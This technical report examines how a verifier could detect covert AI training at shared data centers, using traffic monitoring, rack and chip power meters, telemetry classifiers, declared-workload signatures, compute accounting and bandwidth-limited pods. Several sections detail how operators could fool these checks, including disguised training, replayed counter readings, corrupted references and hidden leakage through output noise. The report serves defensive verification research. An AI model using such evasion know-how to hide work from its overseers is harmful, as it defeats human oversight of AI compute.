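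Model serving also produces large transfers. According to *ARK* (2026), operators now commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines, including for the Kimi chatbot. After prefill, the first machine sends the second its key-value (KV) cache, the intermediate results that the model needs to continue from the prompt. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzed a week of records from one Alibaba application and found that the median of the hourly average transfer times was 1.10 times the prefill time. A volume threshold would not easily remove transfers this large, and a verifier could mistake them for training traffic.

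A machine's communication partners may help to tell training from serving. Deployed serving systems pick a decode machine according to how busy each one is, so a prefill machine may send successive requests to different partners. Partners in a training job stay the same until the job is rearranged. In one 512-GPU job described by Liu and colleagues, each GPU had 64 possible partners but communicated with only nine. A verifier could therefore measure how often each machine's partners change, but neither serving paper tests this as a way to recognize jobs.

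Because a service's prefill and decode machines keep changing partners, their traffic over an hour or a day would link most of them into one group. This grouping is correct if the machines all belong to one service, but it would wrongly combine separate services that share a pool of stored KV caches, an arrangement *ARK* describes as a way to reuse results across machines and requests.

Neither Huawei's nor Alibaba's researchers tested their system at a site that also serves models, so nobody knows how accurate these methods would be there. Finding correctly labeled examples could also be difficult. *OmniPilot* (2026) could identify only 903 serving jobs among the 500,000 jobs in a shared cluster's scheduling records. The records listed each job's utilization and how it ended, but not which model it ran. To protect users' privacy, the study did not read their job scripts, so the actual number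 may have been much higher.

### Traffic that never reaches the switches

Most of the data that training moves may stay inside servers. In the same Llama example, GPUs exchange 35.8 terabytes per iteration within servers because they split individual calculations among themselves, while only 0.89 terabytes cross the network. A monitor that recorded every packet on the network would capture 2.4% of the total. Konishi and colleagues measured a similar imbalance during a 64-server job, in which each GPU exchanged an average of 502 GB/s over NVLink and the busiest network port carried 22.6 GB/s.

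That small fraction is enough for a verifier who only wants to know which machines work together. A bigger problem is that a job inside one rack sends no training exchanges past the rack's switch. At 72 GPUs per rack, a 30-day run of 10²⁴ operations needs at least six racks, so its exchanges would cross the switches between them. If the run took a year, it would need only 32 chips, which would fit in one rack, and a monitor at the spine would record none of their exchanges with one another.

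Newer chip networks could extend this blind spot. InfiniteHBD, a design published at the networking conference ACM SIGCOMM in 2025, links GPUs across a data center through optical connections outside the ordinary network. In its evaluation, almost no traffic crossed between racks through the ordinary switches, even when 7% of the servers had failed. At a site built this way, the verifier would need to monitor the optical connections too.

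Smaller jobs may run on a single server, leaving no traffic between machines in the same job to record. In OmniPilot's cluster, requests for a single H100 or a single A100 made up 81% of demand. On SAKURAONE, 77% of jobs ran on one server, but they used only 1.8% of the total GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more servers used 73%. Missing the single-server jobs would have left little of SAKURAONE's computation unexplained, but one model-development project had that cluster to itself. The unexplained share could be much larger at a site where thousands of servers each run their own copy of a small model.

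Flow records are also a poor way to count the chips in a job. Training software often arranges its data-parallel exchange as a ring, in which each GPU sends to the next. Zabreyko and colleagues explain that one ring produces one flow into a rack and one out, however many of the rack's GPUs belong to it. A spine monitor could therefore identify the racks in a job, but one rack might contribute four chips or all 72. To count them, the verifier would need energy readings or a monitor inside the rack.

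### Who controls the monitoring point

Huawei can trust LLMPrism's records because it controls the switches that produce them. A verifier could not, because the operator decides which ports the switches copy and could leave some out, or alter the records before handing them over.

The verifier could instead record the traffic using passive splitters, which send part of the light in an optical fiber to a second fiber. Splitters run no software, so the verifier does not have to rely on the operator's switches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would use splitters to commit the operator to a record of everything entering and leaving a cluster. The verifier and the operator can check each other's equipment, so they do not need a processor that both trust. But the device sits at the boundary of the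 site, where it cannot record which machines inside exchange data. The paper leaves internal taps to later work.

The operator must also be able to trust the verifier's equipment, which could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests simple, open designs that both sides examine in advance. The operator could scan the finished devices, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what the rest can transmit. The verifier could put its devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and inspect some of them at random.

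According to the same paper, network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys. This limit applies mainly to checks on content, because flow-based grouping needs only addresses, sizes and times, which ordinary encryption leaves readable. An encrypted tunnel, however, can also hide the original addresses. A tap on a server's cable would still identify that server by its physical position, but would not show which machines it communicates with through the tunnel.

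Monitoring all the traffic is likely to be expensive. SAKURAONE has 800 network ports for its GPUs, and a site with 500,000 GPUs might have 500,000 such ports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that checks with small margins of error could require a sensor or tap for every data-center AI chip, or millions of devices in all. Taps farther from the chips would be cheaper but would miss more of the traffic. Recording everything the chips exchange would require manufacturers to redesign the connections between them.

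At a colocation site, a tap on a shared spine would also record traffic from tenants who never agreed to monitoring. The verifier could avoid this by tapping only the cables that leave the racks of the tenant it is monitoring. It would then have to check that those racks had no other connections.

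## What is gained by measuring racks or single chips instead of the whole site?

A verifier can fit power meters and network taps to one tenant's racks and leave out everyone else's. Moving a meter closer to the chips also makes a covert training job easier to find, because the job makes up a larger share of the power the meter measures. The drawback is that this takes many meters, since a site with 500,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 7,000 racks.

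Suppose a covert training job uses 5,000 of those chips, or 1% of the site, and fills 70 racks. If its power drops by 30% in each communication phase, the computers' total power falls by about 0.3%. A meter on any of the 70 racks shows the full 30% drop, while the meters on the other 6,930 racks don't detect the job.

The gain is larger still for a small job. In the earlier worked example, a job needed about 1,340 chips for its training line to match the serving noise at the site meter. By the same formula, it would need only 16 chips on a single rack with nine independent serving groups of eight chips, or 49 if a single copy of a model occupied the whole rack. The 390-chip job, which was invisible in one 16-second frame of site readings, would fill five racks and part of a sixth. On each full rack, its line would have about 20 times the spectral power of the noise from a rack full of serving.

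Kimpson and colleagues expect meters retrofitted to existing data centers to sit at the input to a rack or to the whole facility and take about ten readings a second. Most of the experiments have been done on single chips, and in some of them readings were taken a million times as often.

### What single chips reveal

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, an Nvidia data-center GPU. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The traces covered 17 open language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, sorted the traces into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared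 with 55% for always answering "training".

Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the short step in which the chip changes the model's weights. This step draws less power than the calculations before it, and inference has no similar step. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the data to 38,000 readings a second, so the probe did not need to be so fast.

The inference traces contained only prefill-like passes, with no decoding, so the 97% doesn't show how well the method would separate training from an ordinary chat service. Training is probably harder to distinguish from prefill than from decoding, since training and prefill both keep the arithmetic units busy.

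*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used much slower data from many more chips. The researchers read nine built-in counters on Nvidia GPUs once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. When the researchers trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it classified undisguised work with at least 99% accuracy.

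The classifier had to use changes in the readings over time. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training. A rule based on that ratio alone would confuse those 101 with training. The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, and the researchers did not test serving to many users at once, which is the main background workload at a mixed site.

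A third approach learns only from examples of training. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, the verifier learned from the power readings of one GPU as the GPU trained Llama language models. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to this reference. Inference was farther away, but so was the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, and training the older language model BERT fell near the boundary. The method seems to recognize the training of chatbot-style models rather than training in general, which might suit an agreement about such models but would leave others out.

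None of these classifiers measures the size of a run. In a small 2026 experiment on two V100s, a researcher tried to estimate the number of training operations from the chips' reported power and other signals. The median error was 10.4% on training settings the estimator had not seen. On settings chosen to mislead it, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations look like one of 10²⁵. A simple linear formula using only power had a median error of 12.9%, and adding memory and NVLink traffic made its estimates worse.

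### Disguised training and shared chips

Both of the larger studies also tested training workloads that an operator had altered to look like something else. Detection depended heavily on whether the classifier's training examples included that kind of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every disguise that its examples included. For other disguises, its average detection rate ranged from 43% to 100%. The researchers designed two disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and the detection rates for those were 43% and 87%.

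Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern with their probe. Their classifier detected at least 99% of runs for three of four unfamiliar disguises, and 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69% on the four models for which the researchers report the slowdown.

An operator might also run training and serving on the same chip, in which case even a meter on that chip measures only their combined draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded three such runs on an H200 with a small model (168 million parameters). He then compared three classifiers on these runs. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two of them, one trained on ordinary traces and the other also trained on traces of disguised training. The third was trained on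 recordings from the monitored chip itself.

| Classifier | Hardest of the three shared runs | Prefill wrongly flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Published, ordinary traces only | Missed | 2.4% |
| Published, with disguised training | Caught | 100% |
| Trained on the monitored chip | Caught | 4% |

A verifier who took either published classifier to a new site could not predict which kind of failure to expect. The third classifier did well, but its examples came from the chip it monitored and included that chip's own serving work. Getting such examples requires the operator's cooperation, so Kimpson favors a different test, which compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work.

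### Who controls the measurement

An external probe and an on-chip counter may both report power, but the operator can interfere with them in different ways. Software on the operator's machines reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could make up the values, or replay readings from permitted work while something else runs. Improving the classifier would not help, because its input would be a convincing record of a job other than the one running.

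Rahman and Tajdari accept this limit and say that, to guard against a dishonest operator, their method would need tamper-proof counters, a signed channel that carries the readings to the verifier, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that even the H100 has no built-in way to seal a log of its activity. Adding these protections later could be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that flaws in a chip's security hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so fixing them might mean replacing millions of chips.

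Counters are much more useful to a cloud company that wants to watch its own customers. A customer who rents GPUs usually controls the programs but not the underlying system, so the company can trust the readings. At a mixed site, an honest operator could use the counters to find a tenant's covert training job, but the verifier would depend on the operator to report it.

Monfared and colleagues tried to detect GPU use without trusted counters. In their scheme, the verifier sends a GPU a calculation with random inputs and times the answer. A late answer suggests the chip was busy with other work. They describe the results as indicators of use, not proof, and a delay can't show whether the other work was training or serving.

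The verifier can own an external probe, so the readings don't pass through the operator's chips or software. But the verifier must still trust the installation, so somebody has to check that the probe is on the right cable, that no other cable feeds the chip and that nobody has altered the equipment since the last visit. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need to monitor such probes continuously on site.

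Each kind of reading can be used to check the other. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. The gap averaged 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts for some of the disguised runs, because the disguise kept the main processor busy and only the wall meter registered that activity.

### How many racks to sample

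A verifier does not need a meter on every rack to have a good chance of finding a large job. Suppose the job occupies a fraction f of the racks and the verifier meters n racks chosen at random. Each choice misses the job with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them miss it is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a job runs on 1% of the racks, the chance that 300 meters all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, so they have a 95% chance of finding it. The number of meters needed depends on the job's share of the racks and hardly at all on the size of the site, so small jobs take more meters to find. The table applies the method to the site with 7,000 racks and assumes that each job fills its racks as completely as it can. Its figures are slightly lower than the formula's, or much lower for the smallest jobs, because the verifier never picks the same rack twice.

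| Covert job | Racks it fills | Racks to meter for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 30 days | 542 | 37 |
| 1% of the site | 70 | 290 |
| 10²⁵ operations in 30 days | 54 | 380 |
| 10²⁴ operations in 30 days | 6 | 2,750 |
| 10²⁴ operations in a year | 1 | 6,650 |

A job that runs for a year gives the verifier many chances to detect it. If the verifier could install 300 meters on a new random set of racks every day, it would have a 95% chance of metering even the single rack in the last row within ten weeks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a scheme in which inspectors examine randomly chosen chips. Spreading a run over a longer period lets the operator use fewer chips, but inspectors sample each chip more times during the run, and the operator's chance of escaping detection improves by less than 5%.

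That scheme also allows for an unreliable detector. If a job occupies a fraction f of the racks, and a meter on an occupied rack raises an alarm with probability d, the chance of missing the job after checking n racks is (1 − f·d)ⁿ. With d = 0.5 and f = 1%, the verifier needs about 600 racks instead of 300. In the chip-inspection scheme, d is the chance that an inspected chip has saved a record of the model it was training. Today's chips don't keep such records, but under the scheme they would save them at random times, once every ten days on average, so over a 30-day period d is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. For a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations, an owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 770 inspections a year. Ten million faster chips worldwide would require an estimated 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy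 Agency had in 2021.

Random sampling works only if the operator doesn't know which racks the verifier has chosen. A visible meter reveals the choice, and the operator could then keep covert work off the metered racks indefinitely. To prevent this, the verifier could fit identical sealed boxes to all the racks and put working meters in only some of them. Alternatively, it could meter every rack but analyze only a secret selection of the readings, which would reduce false alarms but not equipment costs.

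The formula also assumes that the job stays in place. A job that moves between racks at random would encounter more meters, but it might leave each rack before the meter there had collected enough data.

Spreading the job thinly causes a bigger problem for rack meters. If the 5,000-chip job used one chip in each of 5,000 racks, most meters would measure a covert chip, but that chip would be only 1.4% of the rack. Its training line would have about 0.4% of the spectral power of the serving noise. Even a full day of ideal readings would reveal only jobs with about four or more chips per rack. Spreading the job would also slow it down, because the chips could no longer exchange data over NVLink within a rack. All of those exchanges would instead cross the switches, where a network monitor could record them.

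Probes on single chips avoid this problem. If 1% of chips are doing covert training, 300 probes on randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however the operator has arranged the job. A rack meter covers 72 times as many chips, but this adds little to the chance of finding the covert job when all the chips in a rack belong to the same job. The choice between the two therefore depends more on access, cost and false alarms than on how many probes or meters the verifier needs.

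Both methods would work less well if chips alternated between training and serving. A covert job that ran only on GPUs left free by live serving, like the batch jobs in Majumder and colleagues' model, might be absent from a rack during busy hours, so a short measurement could miss it. This would lower d in the formula.

A verifier may not need a 95% chance of finding the job that fills 1% of the racks. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that states in an agreement would want any cheating to stay secret, so they can be deterred if the chance of detection times the harm from being caught exceeds what they expect to gain. About 70 randomly placed meters would give a 50% chance of finding that job.

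### False alarms from thousands of meters

Each extra meter adds false alarms. For each of three false-alarm rates measured on single chips, the table shows how many alarms a site running only permitted work would produce per hour if every meter had that rate.

| Detector | One meter | 300 meters | 7,000 meters | 500,000 meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari's classifier | 3.7 | 1,100 | 26,000 | 1.8 million |
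| Kimpson's classifier, during decoding | 6.3 | 1,900 | 44,000 | 3.2 million |
| Kimpson's check against declared work | 0.11 | 34 | 800 | 57,000 |

These rates are rough. The first assumes that the classifier classifies a new 30-second window 120 times an hour and that each mistake counts as an alarm. The second is based on three alarms in less than half an hour of decoding. The third is based on one alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for about 95% of that time. The check raised no alarms during the decoding, which is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

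A site with 7,000 meters can keep false alarms to one a day only if each meter raises no more than one every 19 years on average. With 500,000 meters, the limit is one every 1,370 years. No laboratory could test a single meter for that long, but a site could gather the evidence quickly by running all its meters at once. Three days without an alarm from any of 7,000 meters would support a site-wide rate of no more than one a day, provided that the alarms are independent and the verifier can be sure nobody was training.

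Even a detector that seems accurate can give the verifier many false alarms. Suppose that over one day each meter has a 99% chance of detecting training and a 1% false-alarm rate. At the site where a covert job fills 70 of the 7,000 racks, the verifier would get about 69 correct alarms and 69 false ones. If the job filled only six racks, the verifier would get about six correct alarms and 70 false ones.

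Repeating the measurement would remove false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a particular kind of work. The published classifier that flagged all of Kimpson's prefill would flag it again the next day, and at a site with separate prefill machines it might raise alarms on hundreds of racks for as long as the service ran.

With many meters, a verifier could also check whether the racks with alarms share the same rhythm, as racks in one synchronous training run would. A sample of 300 racks would include an average of three from the 70-rack job. Independent serving racks would be unlikely to share a rhythm by chance, but racks in a permitted training run would also share one. Nobody has measured how much this check would reduce false alarms.

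Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate an unexplained reading and decide whether it resulted from error or cheating. Because inspectors can follow up only so many alarms, there is a limit to how many meters are worth installing.

### Where to put the meters

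One meter on a 72-chip rack costs less per chip than 72 probes inside the servers, and it is easier to reach. Cankaya suggests that verification equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Under either limit, the rack meter could cost as much as the 72 chip probes combined.

Fast probes on chips also produce far more data than rack meters. At two bytes per reading, probes on 500,000 chips would generate 10 terabytes per second if each took 10 million readings a second, or 38 gigabytes per second if each took 38,000. Meters on 7,000 racks, each taking ten readings a second, would produce 140 kilobytes per second. The verifier could avoid storing most of the probe data by having each device analyze its own readings, but it would then need to trust thousands of small computers as well as the probes.

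Fast probes also collect more sensitive data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A tenant might accept a meter that reads its racks ten times a second but refuse a probe that could expose its model. The results at lower sampling rates suggest that a verifier could discard much of the fine detail and still recognize training, although the study did not test how much a spy could learn from the remaining data.

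It would be reasonable to use rack meters for routine monitoring and chip probes only for racks that raise an alarm, plus a small random sample to catch jobs the operator has spread thinly across racks. The rack meters would have to be installed between the chips and any energy storage in the rack, and they would still show no pattern if software held the chips' power draw constant.

The chip-level results can't show how well the rack meters would work. Kimpson says he did not test one probe on several GPUs at once. Rahman and Tajdari recorded up to eight GPUs together, but each chip had its own counters. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule for detecting disguised training relies on a dip in power averaged over 20 milliseconds, which a meter taking ten readings a second could blur or miss.

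The closest test of a shared rack meter is much older and involved no AI. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) put one sensor on a rack of 36 ordinary computers and tried to identify which scientific program was running. When programs ran one at a time, they identified six of the ten well. They then simulated a shared rack by adding together recordings of separate programs, and average accuracy fell as they added more. One program that drew a lot of power remained easy to recognize, with about 93% precision and recall even when combined with ten others. This result is encouraging for a verifier looking for a job that draws most of its rack's power, but the programs were all known in advance and nobody was trying to hide one.

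## Can declarations and separated clusters replace attribution?

A verifier could require the operator to declare every workload, which would put the verifier in a position more like that of Copos and Peisert, who knew every program in advance. It would then compare the site with the declaration and investigate anything the declaration didn't account for, without first having to identify it.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. A data center's declaration would likewise be correct if the listed jobs ran as described, and complete if nothing else ran. A covert training job makes the declaration incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

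### Comparing a chip with its own recordings

A signature check compares sensor readings with a recording of declared work and flags any departure from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could make the recording. They would measure the chips' power or network activity while reading the operator's running code to confirm that the work was permitted. Afterwards they would need only the sensor, unless the workload changed.

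Kimpson found no earlier experiment with such a check on an external sensor, so he tested one on the H200 whose supply current he had recorded for 23.4 hours. He divided the recording into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that measure the pattern of variation but not its size. He then trained an isolation forest on 57 minutes of declared decode, prefill and idling. This algorithm repeatedly splits the examples at random and gives a high score to any window that is easy to separate from the rest.

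The alarm threshold was set using a second set of recordings, 28 minutes of decode and idling from another day. Only 5% of the windows in that set scored above it. The two sets form the reference. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five scored above the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise, although it had never been given an example of training. On the test day, training alternated with declared serving in 188 episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle.

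The margin was thin, since the hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658 and the alarm threshold was 0.629. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose as high as 0.641. None of the disguises had been tuned to defeat this check, and the test left out the disguise that most reduced detection in the earlier studies of classifiers that learned from examples of training workloads.

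### Loud and silent failures

The check depends entirely on its reference, which the verifier has to record on the operator's chips. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some declared work out of the reference.

| Work in the first set (learning) | Work in the second set (threshold) | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm |
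| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, the monitor flagged idle chips as suspicious because it had no earlier data on idling. This made it useless, but the verifier could see that at once and record the missing work.

In the last row, the monitor missed the hidden training, but to the verifier it appeared to work as well as the monitor that caught it. Idling was again missing from the first set, so idle windows got high scores. This time the second set did include idle windows, which raised the threshold to 0.786 so that they would pass. Hidden training scored below that threshold, so it passed too.

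A verifier can catch this failure with a positive control, by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, while the silent one flagged 0.17% of it.

Deliberate corruption of the reference is harder to catch. When training made up about 5% of the second set, the monitor missed one of the disguised runs completely but still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. The monitor would therefore have passed a test that used ordinary training as the positive control, while missing the disguised run. Kimpson concludes that the controls must resemble the hidden work they stand for, and that the verifier must witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. He likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare each item with a template and the hard part is showing that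 the template is genuine.

### Completing the reference at a mixed site

Kimpson's reference covered one small model on one chip and took less than an hour and a half to record. He did not test how the work grows with the number of declared workloads. Suppose a site serves 50 models on four types of chip, with five common settings for each. If each of the 1,000 combinations needed a reference of the same length, the recordings would take about 1,400 hours. The verifier could record many chips in parallel, but inspectors would have to witness all the recordings, and every new model or major software update would require more.

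Some workloads may be similar enough to share a signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open how finely to define a workload, for example, whether one model served on 16 chips and on 128 counts as one workload or two. A broad definition requires fewer recordings but allows a wider range of behavior, which leaves more room for hidden work.

Recording everything on one day isn't enough either. In a rougher test, references taken from about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of those from the rest of the same run.

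Meters that cover several workloads make the task even larger. Suppose a rack has nine serving groups, each of which can be idle, in prefill or in decode. The rack has 55 possible mixtures if all nine groups run the same model, and 19,683 if each runs a different one. The verifier might be able to predict the mixtures by adding up separate recordings, but the tests of programs sharing one GPU show that power does not always add up this way.

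Tenants create a different problem because they can set off the alarm without hiding anything. A company that rents racks for its own software may refuse to let inspectors read its code, and a cloud customer may start a new program at any hour. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. The check is therefore best suited to racks that run a few models for months at a time.

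### Accounting for chip-hours

A verifier can also use compute accounting to test whether the declarations are complete. It adds up the computing the declared jobs needed and compares the total with what the site's chips could have done. If too little is left over for a large training run, the verifier does not need to know how the remainder was used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three ways to do this. One is to estimate the total number of operations from energy readings, which runs into the uncertainty behind the hidden-compute bound. Another is to count the hours in which a chip's physical signature matched a declared job. The third assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently:

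chip-hours accounted for = D/(R·u)

Here D is the number of declared operations, R is the most operations a chip can perform in an hour, and u is the share of R that well-run jobs achieve.

The result depends heavily on u. Suppose a site's 500,000 chips are always busy and the verifier assumes a u of 40%. An honest operator whose jobs reach only 35% could not account for 12.5% of its chip-hours. An operator whose jobs secretly reach 45% could finish the declared work in 89% of the time the verifier expects, freeing the equivalent of about 56,000 chips, or 14 times as many as the 30-day run of 10²⁵ operations needs. The paper suggests offering honest operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, and watching for changes in physical signatures that might reveal an unexpectedly efficient program.

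Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who didn't allow for this would find a large discrepancy at an honest site, but allowing too much would leave room for hidden work.

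### Re-running a sample of the work

Accounting also assumes that the declared jobs took place. So that a verifier can check this, the operator would record the code, the data, the random numbers and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier would then re-run randomly chosen pieces of work and compare the results. Re-running also narrows the hidden-compute bound, but only if the verifier knows the chips' clock speed.

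The sampling works as it does for rack meters. If 0.8% of the declared pieces were fictitious, re-running a sample of 373 pieces would give a 95% chance of including at least one fictitious piece. Re-running the sample takes little computing compared with the original work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the data from model serving would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

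An operator can declare a real job dishonestly by overstating how much computation it needed. The same paper proposes checks for duplicate jobs and for calculations that don't affect the result, and considers such calculations harder to find than duplicates. Re-running an honestly declared job can also give a different result, because chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. For model serving, the operator could avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic and recording which requests the chips processed together.

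The main obstacle is secrecy, because the records contain model weights, training data and customers' prompts. The re-runs would have to happen on a small cluster that both sides trust not to leak them. Cankaya thinks rival states will never trust the same advanced processor, so his design gives each side its own computers in a sealed room and releases a result only if the computers' results match. The verifier's computer also withholds the operator's claimed answer from the chip that does the re-run, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

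At a mixed site, not all tenants would need this treatment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests moving non-AI work to ordinary processors, which are exempt because the accounting covers only AI chips. Where that is impractical, inspectors could read the code of programs that aren't sensitive, or classify a program as non-AI from its data traffic. Customers who own only small amounts of the data a model processes could vouch for it themselves, with spot checks to confirm that the amounts are small. The paper warns that these customers might not notice if a somewhat smaller model than the declared one had processed their data, which would free computing capacity for other work.

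### Fixing the record of what came in and went out

Re-running is of little use if the operator can rewrite its records after learning which pieces the verifier has chosen. The boundary device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would calculate hashes of all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster and send only those to the verifier, while the operator kept the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Months later, the verifier could pick a hash and demand the matching data for a re-run. If the operator had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash.

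The design is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of covert work out of the building, but it cannot directly prevent the work. An operator who could send out even a little hidden information might still benefit from computing in secret, so Cankaya and colleagues say that other methods must check how the chips are used.

Chips produce slightly different outputs even when they repeat the same work, so a check that re-runs the work has to tolerate these differences. The paper estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in them. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generated 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving and that the operator controls every output. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would prevent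 most of this leakage, and the paper cites recent software that does this with little overhead.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device would also need guards or sensors to make sure no other cable or radio link left the cluster.

For colocation tenants, hashes are much less intrusive than copies of their traffic. But a hash is useful only if someone can later produce the data behind it. If a tenant encrypts its own traffic and holds the keys, the landlord can't answer the verifier's challenge, so the tenant would have to agree to take part.

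### Pods that cannot join a large training run

Physical separation can make attribution unnecessary for some chips, because serving text needs far less outside traffic than joining a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into pods with fast internal connections and a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables without access to code.

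The paper works through an example with pods of 128 H100s and the language model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters:

- **Ordinary training.** After each step, every pod must send and receive an update for each parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
- **Serving.** A pod can read about 40,000 tokens of prompts per second. At 17 bits per token, this takes only 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.
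- **Training designed for slow links.** Published methods let each group of chips train alone for about 100 steps before exchanging results, and compress those results about a hundredfold. Together, these savings would cut the traffic to 13.1 megabytes per second.

The paper suggests a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second). That leaves room for the serving traffic but would make even the slow-link training about 100 times slower. Splitting the model's layers among pods would not help much. Under generous assumptions about compression, such a run would process about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 1/2,000 of the rate of Llama's training.

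These figures are meant as an illustration, and newer serving systems would already strain the limit. At the 2,000 tokens per GPU per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, a 128-chip pod would need 4.4 megabits per second for the bare tokens. They note that chat services usually wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. Even at Llama's slower rate of 8,000 generated tokens per second per pod, the formatting would take 13 megabits per second, so a machine outside the pod would have to add it.

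A pod can also train a model by itself. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which 128 chips would reach in about three months at 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second. Reaching 10²⁵ would take them about two and a half years. Pods of this size would therefore help to enforce a threshold of 10²⁵ operations but not one of 10²⁴.

Their greatest benefit may be to make accounting easier. If 400,000 of the site's 500,000 chips were in pods, the verifier would have to account for only the other 100,000. The same error in estimating efficiency would then hide 11,000 chips instead of 56,000. To reduce the hidden number to 3,900, the number needed for the 10²⁵ run, the site would have to put all but about 35,000 chips in pods.

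Reinforcement learning weakens this argument because much of it is generating text, which pods can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that bandwidth limits would not stop a developer from using pods to generate training data. But the limits would make it hard to keep sending the pods an updated model.

### What separation costs

Loading the full Llama model over a link of 1 megabit per second would take 75 days. The paper therefore suggests a physical switch that opens a fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. The verifier would have to watch what passed through this connection, and the operator could no longer replace a faulty model within minutes.

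Images and video would be impractical at this speed, since one 1-megabyte image would occupy the pod's link for eight seconds. Prefill and decode machines would have to sit in the same pod because they exchange large caches. The operator would also lose much of the saving from systems like Valve, which fill spare capacity with other work, because it could no longer run one large job across idle chips in different pods.

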